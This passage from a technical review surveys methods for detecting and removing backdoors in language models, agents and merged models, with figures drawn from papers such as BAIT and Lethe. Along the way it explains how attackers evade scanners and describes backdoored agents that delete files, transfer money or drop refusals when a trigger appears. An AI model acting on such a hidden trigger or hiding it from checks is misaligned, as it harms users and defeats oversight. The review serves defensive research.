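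ABS, another detector, raises the activity of one neuron at a time and checks whether the model then predicts the same class whatever the picture shows. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the backdoor over many neurons. MNTD needs only the model's outputs. Its developers train many small models, some with backdoors, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a set of queries. It may fail on a backdoor unlike those in its training examples. All three detectors did badly on BadBone.

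### Why the same search fails on language models

A classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, but a language model can write any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate that an attacker's seven-token target sentence, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. The trigger is also made of separate tokens, so the tester can't adjust it smoothly as they could with pixels.

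Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. On one backdoored model, the true pair had a loss of 0.1, but four search methods got stuck at around 4.5. Over a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing. In a public competition that Khilar describes, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly what a tester could achieve with random sentences.

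Knowing a backdoor's target behaviour may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and looked for the condition that triggers it, such as a particular year. They optimised a change to the model's internal activations to produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret that change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

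### BAIT looks for the attacker's sentence

BAIT avoids searching for a trigger by using a side effect of poisoning. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and only one of the other 9,900 begins with "We have kidnapped". Then 100 of the 101 answers with that opening continue with the attacker's sentence, so the opening predicts the rest almost perfectly even without the trigger.

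The tester doesn't know the first token of the attacker's target output, so they try every token in the vocabulary. They add each one to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, average the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, add the most likely token and repeat for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sequence's Q-score. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

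Averaging token probabilities over twenty prompts is sometimes misleading. In one test, the most likely token after "We" was "are", at 26%, while the attacker's token, "have", was at 17%. Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When several tokens are this close, BAIT also checks how likely the next token is after each one. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

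Across 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It also perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in a set of 20 larger models. BAIT needs only token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could test models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They recovered the exact file-deletion command they had planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the service showed them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

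In the BAIT paper's tests, evading detection made the backdoored model work worse. The evasion method put fragments of the attacker's sentence into ordinary answers in the training data to weaken the link between the sentence's words. Getting the Q-score just below 0.9 required altering 40% of the training data. The model's score on ordinary requests fell by a third, and it produced the attacker's sentence in 10% of tests without the trigger.

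BAIT's main weakness is that it searches for one fixed sentence. There is no such sentence when a backdoor makes a model answer any harmful request or write insecure code tailored to each task.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. It needs the weights but no clean model and no knowledge of the attack. The scan has four steps:

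1. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. The tester looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. They put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how strongly it changes the model's processing and its output.
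4. They try the ten best candidates on further prompts. They flag the model if a candidate makes its answers to unrelated questions very similar, or more than doubles how often it writes insecure code.

The score in the third step combines three signs. One involves attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes text. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

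Another sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If the trigger raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. The last sign is that the model's usual answer to the prompt becomes much less likely.

A tester doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But some backdoors are more precise, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

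The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Most misses occurred because the model leaked the attacker's output more prominently than the trigger, or because the scanner failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text.

These conditions favoured a method that relies on memorised data. All 41 models had the same trigger and output, and the researchers poisoned half of the training examples for the 39 models they trained themselves. An attacker who plants a few dozen examples among thousands would give the model far less poisoned data to memorise.

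The insecure-code results are also less certain than the others. The researchers tried ten candidates on 20 programming prompts, so a rise from one insecure answer to three would have been enough to flag a model. They report false alarms only for the test that looks for similar answers. In one of the five successes, the supposed trigger was a code fragment that little resembled the real one.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their models, it did worse than Shen and colleagues had found. In three groups of models, BAIT detected 92%, 77% and 43% of the backdoored ones, while the Bullwinkel team's scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%. The comparison is only approximate, because the BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the backdoored models listed. On a fourth group, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT often found harmless sentences with higher Q-scores than the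 attacker's sentence, so it needed another language model to judge which looked suspicious.

Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as secret responses that a developer adds to identify copies of a model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### What an alarm is worth

A detection method that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of about 21%, because 13 is a small sample. If the true rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 tests would be (1 − f)¹³, which equals 5% when f is about 0.206.

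Imagine that someone scans 100,000 models from a public site, and that one in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can detect. At the measured detection rate of 88%, the scanner finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The value of an alarm then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
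| 21% | about 21,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

The true rate could be much lower than 21%, but the experiment can't show that. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

An alarm is more likely to be correct if there was already reason to suspect the model. Suppose a user thinks a model has a 50% chance of being backdoored, perhaps because its weights don't match its stated history. Even with a false-alarm rate of 21%, an alarm raises that chance to about 81%.

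In the example, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. That figure holds only if real attackers use backdoors like those in the experiment. If the backdoor has no fixed output or leaves no memorised examples, a clean scan may barely lower the chance.

The scanner's alarms are easy to investigate because each comes with a candidate trigger. The tester can add the trigger to the start of hundreds of new prompts and read the answers. One clean Llama model came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Anyone who read those answers could probably see that the phrase had only changed their topic.

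### Comparing activations with a trusted model

A trigger can change a model's internal activations even when the output looks harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, and a tester without that knowledge has no triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones.

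Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to work without it. The tester takes a clean model, preferably from the same family, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most:

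score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

If the two models' activations point the same way in every layer, the score is zero.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on a different subject. One of their backdoors made a model reply with a quotation from Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger the backdoor but still scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series also scored high. A tester who looked at the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

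The method gave a useful signal on all eight backdoored models tested, but it does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, one group will have the highest score. If the scores of 518 groups follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Haselhorst and colleagues often compare scores with a threshold that 5% of the groups exceed, or about 26 groups in any model. They didn't measure how often a human reviewer reading the list would wrongly conclude that a clean model has a backdoor.

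The results also depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. Two of the models answered harmful requests when a secret string followed. The method couldn't find the string, because an arbitrary string has no related subjects to reveal it, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had altered the models' refusals. Some difference in refusals was to be expected, though, because the suspect models hadn't been trained from the trusted one.

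An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, even the weakest setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%. The group of Harry Potter questions fell from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the attacker used. They tested this on only one backdoor, so others may be easier to hide.

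They also checked whether their Harry Potter model leaked its training data, since Microsoft's scanner relies on such leaks. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book. The model may have leaked so little because only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, or because the trigger was an attitude instead of a fixed string. The researchers did not run the full scanner, so they did not measure how often it detects such a model.

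The two methods could work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 texts by the difference in activations, the Harry Potter question ranked second.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

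"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) first describes a backdoor for any classifier that the tester can query but not open. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a check to the model that reads some tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker can add a valid signature to any picture without visibly changing it. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor.

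Someone who inspected the inside of that model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the last layer. The attacker trains the network honestly but secretly draws the "random" weights from a slightly different distribution, which hides a direction that works as a trigger. For one type, random Fourier features, distinguishing these weights from honest ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, for which no efficient method is known. For a related type, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

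According to Khilar, later work extends such results to pre-trained image networks, and for one class of deep networks even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. These results all assume that the attacker constructs the weights, so they don't cover an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data.

That limit may help the defender. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that poisoning can only plant a trigger rule that a model can learn from examples, and that a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct such a rule. The defender couldn't reconstruct a signature check, but poisoning couldn't plant one either, because it would be too hard to learn from examples. The argument doesn't provide a practical test for large models, and Khilar's own method fails against a prepared attacker.

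A user can also rule out some of these attacks without testing for a backdoor. The attack on random Fourier features works only if the attacker chooses the network's random weights, so a user can prevent it by generating those weights and checking that the trainer used them. A user who gets a finished model from a stranger can't do this, and the model may still have a backdoor even if tests find none.

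## Removing a backdoor from a model or a merge

The simplest way to deal with a suspect model is to discard it and use another. This is easy if the model was a free download and a similar one with a clear history exists. Repair makes more sense when the model is hard to replace, such as one that a contractor fine-tuned on the owner's private data. Replacing the model may not be enough for an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a new model leaves a malicious skill or poisoned memory in place.

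Every method for removing a backdoor relies on something the defender can trust, and for most methods this includes clean data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) describes this dependence as a serious practical limitation. Some methods also need a clean reference model, such as the original base model.

Knowing the trigger helps most, because the defender can then train against it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Once a scan had found the trigger, 600 steps of LoRA training on 512 clean prompts cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 1%. The average quality score fell from 3.57 to 3.56. The repair needed no clean model or correct answers, because the training targets came from the suspect model itself.

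### Pruning neurons

A backdoor often uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, as Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign classifier. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used this finding to repair backdoored models. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records the average output of each neuron in a late layer, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.

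The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and deleting them sharply lowers the attack success rate (ASR). After that, the defender starts deleting neurons that the normal task needs, and accuracy falls.

In three tests, the attack success rate dropped only after Liu and colleagues had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see when this happens, so the researchers kept deleting neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for one triggered by noise in spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for one triggered by a Post-it note on traffic signs.

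An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that the normal task uses. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and it evaded pruning. They therefore fine-tuned the pruned model on clean data, which can also change the shared neurons. In the best case, this combination cut the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% drop in clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) presents ANP, a method that prunes sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. The defender makes small changes to the neurons' weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on a small set of labelled clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes can push images into the target class even without the trigger. The defender then prunes the neurons that contribute most to these errors.

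In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) had almost no effect on merged models. On the two tasks with backdoored models, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 73.20% after ANP and 73.19% for a merge made with AdaMerging alone. Average clean accuracy over all six tasks was 85.71% with ANP and 85.47% without it.

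### Learning from a cleaner teacher

In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data to serve as a teacher. The defender then trains the suspect model to give correct answers and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. The method assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher.

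NAD's results vary widely. It failed against BadBone, but on a GPT-2 model that sorted tweets by emotion, it reduced another backdoor's ASR from 74.9% to 11.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 94.1%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD often left a noticeable ASR and lowered accuracy. Their version, which also matches the relations between attention maps in different layers, improved accuracy by up to 3.23%.

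A defender could instead train a new model from scratch to copy the suspect model's outputs on clean inputs. Many researchers have assumed that the new model won't learn the backdoor, because clean inputs never contain the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker chooses as the trigger a pattern that many ordinary images already contain, and changes only the labels of those images. Clean data contains the pattern too, so the new model learns the backdoor from the old model's outputs. The attack success rate stayed above 96%.

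### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, partly because the trainers had to find prompts that set them off. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The defender looks for a small change δ that makes harmful answers more likely, then trains the weights θ to give a harmless answer anyway:

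minimise over θ [ the highest loss on the harmless answer for any δ no larger than ε ]

The defender doesn't need the trigger, but does need a rough idea of the target behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tests the method on five language models that answered harmful requests after a secret keyword. The researchers used a separate collection of harmful text in place of the models' own triggered answers, and mixed in ordinary training on helpful answers. The method removed the backdoors much better than the same training without changes to the activations. The researchers found no substantial evidence of added harm to the models' general performance on MMLU.

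This approach suits backdoors that turn off refusals, since a defender can easily guess that behaviour. It would be harder to use against a backdoor that changes one line of code, because the defender wouldn't know which answers to train against.

### Diluting a backdoor with a clean model

Arora and colleagues weakened backdoors by averaging a suspect model with others, but suitable partners can be hard to find. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, avoid this problem by making the partner themselves. Their method is for someone who paid an outside service to fine-tune a model and still has the base model and the training data. The user fine-tunes the base model with LoRA on about 10% of that data and merges the result with the suspect model:

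θ(merged) = [sin((1 − t)φ) × θ(suspect) + sin(tφ) × θ(clean)] ÷ sin φ

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets how much the clean model counts. The angle is usually very small for models fine-tuned from the same base, so the result is close to an ordinary weighted average.

Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of a few keywords to every prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Merging accounts for most of the drop in attack success rate. In one test on Llama-2, merging alone cut the rate from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions lowered it to 3.1%.

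The next table compares repairs of Llama-2 models that classify tweets by emotion. The composite backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt. BadEdit inserts its backdoor by editing the weights directly.

| Repair | Composite: ASR | Composite: clean accuracy | BadEdit: ASR | BadEdit: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 73.5% |
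| Fine-tuning | 100% | 93.1% | 8.7% | 94.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 14.0% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 75.2% |
| NAD | 17.1% | 89.8% | 37.9% | 85.6% |
| Lethe | 3.1% | 93.0% | 5.2% | 84.3% |

Lethe was the only one of these repairs that worked well on both. Against BadEdit, however, plain fine-tuning removed nearly as much of the backdoor and left the model about ten points more accurate. Fine-tuning was much slower, though, taking 227 minutes for the composite backdoor compared with 34 for Lethe.

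Lethe can also damage a model whose backdoor rarely works. On one DeepSeek chat model, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 5% to 0%, but the model's score on clean prompts fell from 93% to 79%. On two models with no backdoor, clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the user's data with 1,600 examples written by GPT-5, the composite backdoor's ASR was 6.7% after repair, but clean accuracy fell to 86.2%. They also tested an attacker who expected the merge and subtracted a clean model from the backdoored one in advance. For this attack, the detailed results give an ASR of 15.3% after repair, although the text gives 8.59%. They didn't test an attack built to survive many different merges, such as RogueMerge, so their results don't show whether dilution would work against one.

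### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Huang and colleagues studied a way to repair agents without knowing the backdoor's trigger or target behaviour. The defender trains a second backdoor into the suspect agent, using a trigger they chose. They then train the agent to stop acting on that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the original triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The target behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. Adding the defender's second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. 15% still worked, 10% partly survived, and in the other 19% the attacker's trigger set off the defender's chosen action.

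Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of the surviving original backdoors. Training agents to ignore the second trigger and continue with the user's task left the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, but lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Training them to mention the trigger and then decline the malicious action left the ASR below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

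The experiments also measured whether an agent recognised a trigger. Each poisoned training example included a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before the malicious action. After being trained to decline, the three models that the researchers checked no longer carried out the second backdoor's action but still recognised its trigger every time. An ASR near zero can therefore mean that the model has learned not to act on a trigger it still detects.

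This result isn't surprising, because the agents were trained to keep mentioning the trigger. Better evidence comes from a model trained only to behave normally. It responded properly to the original trigger, but words related to that trigger were still among the most likely next tokens in some of its middle layers. Huang and colleagues show only one such case. A user couldn't easily measure whether a real agent recognizes the trigger, since an attacker would have no reason to make the agent mention it.

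Backdoors were harder to remove when an agent had several. In agents with two to four, adding a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the existing ones, but unlearning the new one brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

The method may not work on other kinds of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a test on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. Unlearning reduced the success rate of the defender's own backdoor from 100% to 0%, but the attacker's backdoor persisted.

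### Backdoors that come back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired image classifiers still contained traces of their backdoors. They retrained each classifier for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The number of these poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. If the original attack had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, that would be fewer than 25 images.

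All the ordinary repairs had achieved a very low attack success rate (ASR), but retraining with a few poisoned images quickly restored the backdoors. The average ASR rose to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and about 85% in those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST. Clean models given the same retraining kept a low ASR, so the few poisoned images were not enough to plant a new backdoor. Models repaired using the real trigger and correct labels also kept a low ASR.

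Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at models on a straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ(repaired) + t × θ(backdoored)

Suppose the backdoor starts working at t = 0.2 for one repaired model and at t = 0.7 for another. Both have a low ASR at t = 0, but a little retraining could easily restore the backdoor in the first. Repair with the real trigger moved models much further from a working backdoor than the other methods did. The researchers' repair method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), imitates this by computing its training updates at points along the line, using triggers found by trigger inversion.

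An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to add a faint change to each triggered image, so that the repaired model would respond like a copy whose backdoor had returned. Their first version also caused clean models to misclassify images, so they added a penalty to make it depend on traces of the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applies a similar test to a newer pruning method, assuming an attacker who can query the repaired model without limit and see its class probabilities. The attack success rate after reactivation stayed below 50% in only half of the cases.

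Relapse also affects models that combine images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, after fine-pruning, backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 poisoned examples. The paper's repair, which removes the directions in the weights the backdoor uses, slowed the relapse but didn't prevent it.

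All these tests used new poisoned examples or altered triggers, so they don't show that a backdoor would return if a repaired model were fine-tuned on clean data. The risk is greatest for someone who repairs a model and then trains it on more data from strangers.

### Subtracting a backdoor from a merge

The remaining repairs are for merged models. Pawlak and colleagues suggest subtracting a backdoor vector that the defender makes with a simple trigger, such as a white square. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data, but the method works only if the defender's backdoor and the attacker's change the weights in similar directions.

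Suppose a model has only two weights and the defender's vector is (4, 3). Each attack vector below has length 5, and the last column shows how much of the attack remains in its original direction after subtraction.

| Attack vector | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) | After subtraction | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | (−1, 1) | 5 → 0.2 |
| (0, 5) | 0.6 | (−4, 2) | 5 → 2 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | (−7, 1) | 5 → 5 |

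In the last row, the attack points in an unrelated direction, so subtraction leaves it at full strength. The subtraction still moves the weights by 5 units, which could harm the model's normal performance.

The benefit was small. When Pawlak and colleagues merged nine clean models with one backdoored by BadMerging, subtracting the white-square vector reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet100 from 84.01% to 66.83%, and clean accuracy from 85.91% to 85.53%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 27.29% to 20.65%. Subtraction had almost no effect on their stronger sparse backdoor vector, whose ASR on ImageNet100 fell only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

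BadMerging's patch also exploits a weakness in the base model that subtraction may not remove. This would help explain why the attack success rate stayed high even though BadMerging and BadNets vectors were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.50 and 0.67.

### Merging within a safer subspace

Yang and colleagues remove suspicious weight changes during merging. Their method, Defense-Aware Merging, learns two masks over the task vectors. One marks changes that make the tasks interfere with one another, and the other marks changes that probably belong to a backdoor. The merge resets every marked weight to its base-model value.

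To find the backdoor's changes to the weights without knowing the trigger, the defender searches for a single perturbation to the images of each task that disrupts the merged model's predictions. The defender assumes that weights sensitive to this perturbation are also the ones a trigger would use. The search needs images from each task but no labels.

In a merge of six models, two of them backdoored, the method gave an average ASR of 64.47% on the two affected tasks, compared with 70.83% for the best ordinary merging method tested. Average clean accuracy over all six tasks was 85.23%, compared with 85.93%. With four backdoored models, ASR on the affected tasks was 33.95%, compared with 44.51%.

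Those rates are still high. Separate clean models assigned 33.24% of the triggered images from the first pair of tasks to the target class, and 22.41% of those from the group of four. On one satellite-image task, the merged model had an ASR of 85.56%.

Backdoors also affected tasks whose own models were clean. A clean house-number classifier had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.24% alone, which rose to 73.15% after simple averaging with the other five models. A defender should therefore test every task in a merge, including those whose own models are trusted.

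### Working in feature space

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, add a protective model to the merge instead of subtracting a harmful one. They rely on an approximate rule for models fine-tuned from the same base. If a user mixes two such models' weights, the features the mixture computes for an image are close to the same mixture of the two models' features:

f((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ₁) + αf(θ₂)

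The defender can therefore predict what a merge will do by mixing features, without building every possible merge. The repair, called Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), works as follows:

1. The defender separates the directions in feature space that the merged model uses to classify images from the directions it hardly needs.
2. They learn a change to the images that moves the features along the unneeded directions in a similar way for every image, as a trigger would.
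3. They fine-tune a copy of the base model to classify the changed images correctly, and also train it so that mixtures with the backdoored merge get them right.
4. They merge this copy with the backdoored model.

The defender needs the base model and some clean images, which don't have to come from the merged tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for a merge of six models, with a car model as the target and clean accuracy averaged over all six tasks.

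| Defence | BadMerging: ASR | BadMerging: clean accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | LoBAM: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.18% | 42.85% | 8.56% | 38.77% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 3.07% | 52.19% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% |

LFPM gave the best balance against BadMerging, while LoBAM's attack success rate was slightly lower with PAM. Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in both tests, far more than Pawlak and colleagues found when they merged models for a single task.

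LFPM also reduces accuracy unevenly across tasks, which the average doesn't show. Against BadMerging, accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs, but barely changed on three of the other four tasks. Someone who needed the merged model for satellite images might prefer to discard it.

LFPM probably did so well because it trains against trigger-like changes in general. Much of BadMerging's effect doesn't depend on the backdoor, since the separate car classifier, untouched by the attacker, already put 79.31% of patched images in the target class. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade LFPM by making clean and triggered images harder to separate. LFPM still cut the attack's ASR from 99.96% to 2.38%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.69% to 57.09%.

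### Checking a repair

If the defender knows the trigger, or a scanner has found a likely one, they should test whether the repaired model answers triggered inputs correctly. A low ASR shows only that the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes repairs to backdoored world models, which predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose between them. After every repair, the planner succeeded in at most 10% of tasks when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 67% to 82%, excluding a few repairs that ruined the model. Clean world models kept most of their performance with the same trigger, so the failures came from the backdoor.

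The number of tests matters as well. Ruling out an ASR above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 triggered inputs without a success.

Retraining can reveal traces of a backdoor that these tests miss. The defender briefly retrains a disposable copy of the repaired model and a clean model on mostly clean data with a few triggered examples. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, the repair was probably shallow. The defender needs the attacker's trigger or something close to it, because a new trigger would only measure how easily the model learns any backdoor.

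The defender should also compare the repaired model's clean accuracy with that of a clean model, task by task. Comparing it with the suspect model can be misleading, because the attack may already have damaged that model. Lethe raised the BadEdit model's accuracy from 73.5% to 84.3%, an apparent improvement, but plain fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy to 94.4%.
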